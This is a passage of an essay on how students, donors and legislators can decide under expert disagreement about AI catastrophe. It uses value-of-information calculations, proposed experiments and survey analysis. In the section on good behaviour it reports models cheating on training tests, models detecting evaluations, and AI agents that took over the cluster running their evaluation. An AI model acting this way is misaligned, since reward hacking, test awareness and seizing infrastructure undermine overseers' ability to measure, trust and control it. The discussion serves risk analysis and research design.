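Taking a year's leave from university would keep more options open than dropping out. If timelines are short, the student can start safety work at once, and if the expected progress doesn't come, they can go back. If timelines are long, subjects such as statistics and programming keep the most options open because they are useful in many fields. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether you could become motivated to work on a problem, and a student who would be miserable in AI safety should weigh that heavily under any timeline.

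### A donor

The right policy for a donor depends mainly on how much they can give. Karnofsky says worldview diversification makes no sense for an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. A gift of that size is too small to cause diminishing returns, so the donor loses nothing by giving all of it to the best option. Splitting it would mostly protect the donor from feeling they had chosen wrongly.

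A foundation has a stronger reason to split its money. Suppose it could pay for both the AI project, worth 0.10 percentage points, and the pandemic project, worth 0.07. If Karnofsky's rule about diminishing returns also holds for smaller increases, doubling the AI project's budget would raise its benefit by only 23%, to about 0.12 points, while funding both projects would achieve 0.17.

Timelines affect what a foundation should fund within each field. If timelines are short, it should pay for work that produces results within a year or two, such as security at AI companies and tests for dangerous behaviour. If they are long, it can pay to train researchers and build new fields. A robust portfolio includes some of each, with extra money for work useful in both cases, such as protecting hospitals and power stations from cyberattacks.

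Foundations can keep their options open by hiring specialists in several causes, so that they can increase spending quickly if their views change. Karnofsky found that one full-time specialist per cause, with part-time help from one to three colleagues, brought a large benefit, and that adding more staff usually brought much less. Saving money also keeps options open, but only if timelines are long. At 5% interest a fund grows by 63% in ten years, but that growth comes too late if a catastrophe happens in three.

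### A legislator

American legislators face a real version of this choice. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a pause in AI development would prevent it but cost 10. The legislator could also pay 0.5 units to set up an agency with the power to order a pause if it sees clear signs of danger. The agency has a 60% chance of seeing a real danger in time under long timelines, but only a 5% chance under short ones. The table shows each law's expected benefit after costs, using the two experts' estimates of the risk.

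| Law | Expert A (20%) | Expert B (0.12%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| Power to pause, long timelines | 10.3 | −0.4 | 4.9 |
| Power to pause, short timelines | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| No new law | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If timelines are long, the power to pause has the highest average, keeps options open and is robust, since it does very little harm even if B is right. If timelines are short, it is nearly useless. The legislator must then choose between pausing, which B would consider a waste, and doing nothing, which A would consider reckless, because no available law does tolerably well under both views.

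Governments may also be slow to use such a power. LEAP's median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030.

If we trust both experts equally, an immediate pause almost exactly breaks even, so the decision depends on how much harm a pause would do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little. If a pause did 1 unit of harm instead of 10, its average net benefit would be 9 units, and it would be worthwhile at any risk above 1%. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause could stop superintelligence from ever being built, and that this would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a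 pause did 30 units of harm, even A would oppose it.

A legislator has to vote for or against a ban, but can divide a budget between catastrophic risks and present harms. Some measures make sense whichever expert is right. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two opposing teams agree that governments should hire people who understand AI, protect independent researchers who test it, and watch for rapid advances that a company keeps secret. Patel concludes from the discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil that the United States should stop antagonising China, to preserve the option of a global treaty it may later need.

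### When to wait

Disagreement is a good reason to wait if better evidence will arrive in time and could change the decision, and if the same options will still be available. A student choosing a specialism may be in that position. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil does not, so a student who can put off the choice for a year will learn something important and lose little by waiting.

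Waiting is much riskier if the evidence is likely to come too late. The AI safety researcher Irving fears this will happen with AI, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). A legislator who waits for experts to agree is in effect choosing to let development continue, and should judge that choice by the same standards as any other.

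Waiting can also eliminate options. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to slow down later. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year unless companies slow down. He also worries that China could steal a company's most advanced system partway through an intelligence explosion. It could then be too risky for the company to slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

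Opponents of a pause use the same kind of argument. wolajacy says that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be difficult to restart. Grace thinks there is little risk of an extremely long pause, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much good. Anyone following the advice to keep options open therefore still has to judge whether a mistaken pause or a mistaken decision to continue would be harder to undo.

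Extinction is clearly harder to reverse than a delay in AI development. wolajacy expects computer chips to keep improving even if investment collapses, so a later generation could probably resume the work more cheaply. But a delay could also do permanent harm, since some people would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. A pause that expires after a fixed period unless legislators renew it would limit that harm, although even a short pause might frighten investors away.

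## What deeper technical knowledge would settle

A non-specialist with time before a decision could spend it learning how AI works. Study would teach them only what is already public, so whether it would help depends on why the experts disagree. Two engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is safe can check the original calculations, drive loaded lorries onto it, or wait to see whether it collapses. Similarly, a dispute about AI can end when someone shares an answer they already have, someone runs an experiment, or an event decides the matter.

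Much of the knowledge that matters here is private. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most informative evidence about AI's role in AI research is the AI companies' own productivity figures and records of code changes. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) makes the same point about the evidence on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without new chips, and discusses the case for making the data public. A machine learning professor outside those companies has no more access to the data than a beginner does.

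### Questions that would change someone's mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question, and some cruxes are more useful than others. The value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to move their estimate, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the 2023 adversarial collaboration, give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer to a question will be reassuring and lower the estimate to 6.2%. Otherwise, the estimate will rise to 29.7%.

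0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of the possible later estimates has to equal the present one, because anyone who expects an answer to make them more worried on average should be more worried already. But the estimate will move whichever answer comes, either down by 18.8 points or up by 4.7. The average size of the move is 7.5 points:

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5

Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale instead of percentage points because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On their scale, the answer in this example is worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The most informative question for each concerned participant was typically worth about that much, while the figure for each sceptic was typically nearly 10%.

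The rule about averages also limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate above 1%. A sceptic who expects their estimate to change very little may therefore be reasoning consistently rather than being stubborn.

The table shows the two groups' median answers about five events that might happen by 2030. The medians come from different people, so they do not average out exactly as one person's estimates should.

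| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| A solution to alignment that should work in theory | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Outside evaluators find that AI has dangerous autonomy | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
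| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US rules require testing before AI is deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The groups were 70 points apart on whether the United States would require testing, yet the median person in each would not have changed their estimate of the risk either way. Disagreements like this are easy to settle, but doing so isn't worthwhile for this purpose. AI has probably solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which would settle the question about mathematics, but by these forecasts even that impressive result should hardly change anyone's estimate of catastrophe.

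Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the concerned group expected to learn the most from whether respected alignment researchers changed their minds. They expected to learn the second most from whether major powers went to war, which studying machine learning does little to help anyone predict. They expected to learn less from any technical result.

### Questions that would bring two people together

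The value of discrimination measures how far the answer to a question should narrow the gap between two people. The best shared question in the collaboration was whether outside evaluators would find dangerous autonomy in AI systems. If they did, the gap between the concerned participant Yael and the sceptic Blake would grow from 22.7 points to about 30.3; otherwise it would shrink to 19.2.

To weight those two outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combined Yael's 31.5% chance of the finding with Blake's 15%, using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 1.2 points narrower than before. (Weighting the rounded gaps by hand gives about 21.7.)

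Even that small improvement depends on the two disagreeing about what the evaluators will find. By Yael's probabilities, Yael's estimate will on average stay where it is, and so will the gap. The gap narrows on average only by Blake's probabilities, because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does, and so gives Yael a higher chance of being reassured.

Other questions would probably widen the disagreement. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower it to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire put the risk at 0.0000001% and would not change that estimate in either case. Weighted in the same way, the chance that at least three of the researchers halve their estimates is only about 5%, so the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

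### What would settle the main disputes

**Computing power.** AI companies may already have much of the evidence on whether a shortage of chips would hold back automated research. Whitfill and Wu's results pointed in opposite directions depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether they do. Companies could investigate this by finding the smallest experiment in which each improvement they have adopted beat the old method. Forethought's researchers discuss the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a large model for each input, as breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale. If most breakthroughs are like that, AI researchers with small budgets for experiments will tend to miss them.

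Randomised trials would be more direct, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run some. A company could give some projects twice as many AI agents, others twice as much computing power, and others both. People who expect an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips should predict that extra agents alone would speed up research a good deal.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) makes the sceptical case. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises it as the claim that faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam should therefore expect extra agents to achieve little without extra chips. Even if the trial supported Naam, a slower explosion would still be possible if AI also improved the chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which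 automating both AI research and chip research fast enough could start an explosion.

**Skills that are hard to check.** Experiments can test whether skills spread from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that need judgement. Checkable tasks are easier to train for, partly because AI can practise them very quickly in simulation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess this way in four hours. Reorganising a hospital is much harder to simulate well.

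A public model that gets better at legal advice may have learned from examples the company bought from lawyers rather than from practice in mathematics, so its improvement doesn't show whether skills transfer between fields. To test this, a company could train two copies of a model, give one much more practice in mathematics and programming, and ask experts to rate both copies' legal advice and research plans without knowing which is which. People who think the skills transfer should predict clearly better ratings for the copy with more practice, while those who expect a data bottleneck should predict almost no improvement until the company collects examples from law and research.

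A negative result might not persuade the optimists, who expect automated researchers to discover a way of learning that needs very little data from any new field. It would not surprise Patel, who already accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems. Both sides expect ordinary benchmark scores to keep rising, so a better test has to distinguish real understanding from skilful variation on known examples. Sarma and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to build one.

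**Good behaviour.** Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice, which Patel calls another important crux. Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to do it more cleverly. A developer could check this by running two sets of tests on each new model, one also used in training and one kept out of it. Christiano's account predicts that cheating will fall on the familiar tests but persist on the hidden ones. People who expect good behaviour to last should predict a fall on both.

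Hidden tests become less useful if a model can detect that it is being tested. They are also weak evidence about AI of a different design. In Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would work more like a brain, expects the next generation to be less friendly than today's Claude. Excellent behaviour from Claude would not refute his prediction.

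Real incidents are open to interpretation too. Christiano describes one in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks an attempted takeover would follow a similar course, but notes that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. A worried person may expect those steps to come next, while a sceptic may think their absence matters most. Nobody can safely test beforehand whether a system strong enough to overpower people would choose not to.

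**Institutions.** We will learn how fast governments and companies respond to danger mainly from real events, but a drill could provide some evidence earlier. If a company's directors agreed, auditors could plant a realistic false warning in its monitoring system and measure how long the staff took to notice it, stop the work and inform the government. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Christiano's view that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. Christiano should therefore expect a slow response or none. The 2023 sceptics, one of whom thought AI experts underrate imperfect but very good safeguards, should expect a prompt one. A drill is easier than a real emergency, though, because nobody has to give up a valuable product for long.

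How quickly ordinary organisations will adopt AI may be even harder to settle in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while studies found little effect on the wider economy. This is consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy. Some people also expect much more capable systems to solve their own adoption problems, and no one can test that with today's figures.

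### Does learning about AI safety make people worried?

If experts dismissed AI risk mainly because they hadn't read about it, further study would settle much of the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this explanation in a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew various technical terms.

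Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlap. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

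The respondents who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the links between knowledge and opinion were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

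Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would also make the worried more familiar with the research. A person's job could also explain both their familiarity and their worry. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, apparently about eight people, and most of them came from the fellowship that paid for the survey.

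Even eight people can have a large effect. Suppose 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight, including all eight safety researchers, and none of the eight agreed with the statement about turning AI off. That is plausible because their average score was 1.29, close to the strongest possible disagreement. If the other 12 agreed at the same 41% rate as everyone else, about 25% of the 20 would agree. That would account for more than half of the difference between 41% and 15%, even if learning about scalable oversight changed nobody's answer.

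The low response rate adds to the doubt. People who know the safety literature well but think little of it may have ignored the email, which would make knowledge and concern seem more closely linked than they are.

Field also tested whether reading causes concern by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted towards concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of what months of study would do. The 2023 sceptics came closer to that kind of study, since they were given a reading list on AI risk and most also questioned specialists, and their estimates barely moved. A convincing test would assign people at random to study AI safety for months, including some with no strong opinion at the start.

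### What months of study would achieve

A non-specialist who studied machine learning for several months would become much better at spotting bad arguments. One example is the claim that AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow, which makes future systems sound impossible to predict. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten parts of an answer are right, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each part right. As that chance rises steadily, the test score stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump.

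| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model's underlying skill can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then shoots up. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which such apparent jumps disappeared when researchers used a smoother measure. Someone who understands this effect will ask how a test was scored before drawing any conclusion from a sudden rise.

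Study also helps people interpret evaluations. When researchers hid one of the answer options in questions from a well-known exam for AI, GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the exam during training. Other checks need hardly any technical knowledge, and a reader can learn within days to ask who paid for a test, who saw the questions, and which model took it. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

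Months of study probably won't settle a non-specialist's view of long-term risk, since experts still disagree after years of it. Everyone in Field's survey was supposed to have graduate training in machine learning or at least a year's professional experience, yet they divided almost evenly over whether people overstate catastrophic risks. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

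A student may well finish with a strong opinion anyway, but that opinion could depend on who taught the course. By the rule about averages, someone who puts the risk at 5% and is sure that an honest course of study would raise their estimate to 20% should move to 20% now. If they can't predict which way the course would move them, they have no reason to change their estimate before taking it.

Long study makes the most sense for people who want to do technical work themselves or judge individual research proposals. A donor or legislator would probably gain more from learning how to question evaluations and paying a specialist to examine the difficult ones.
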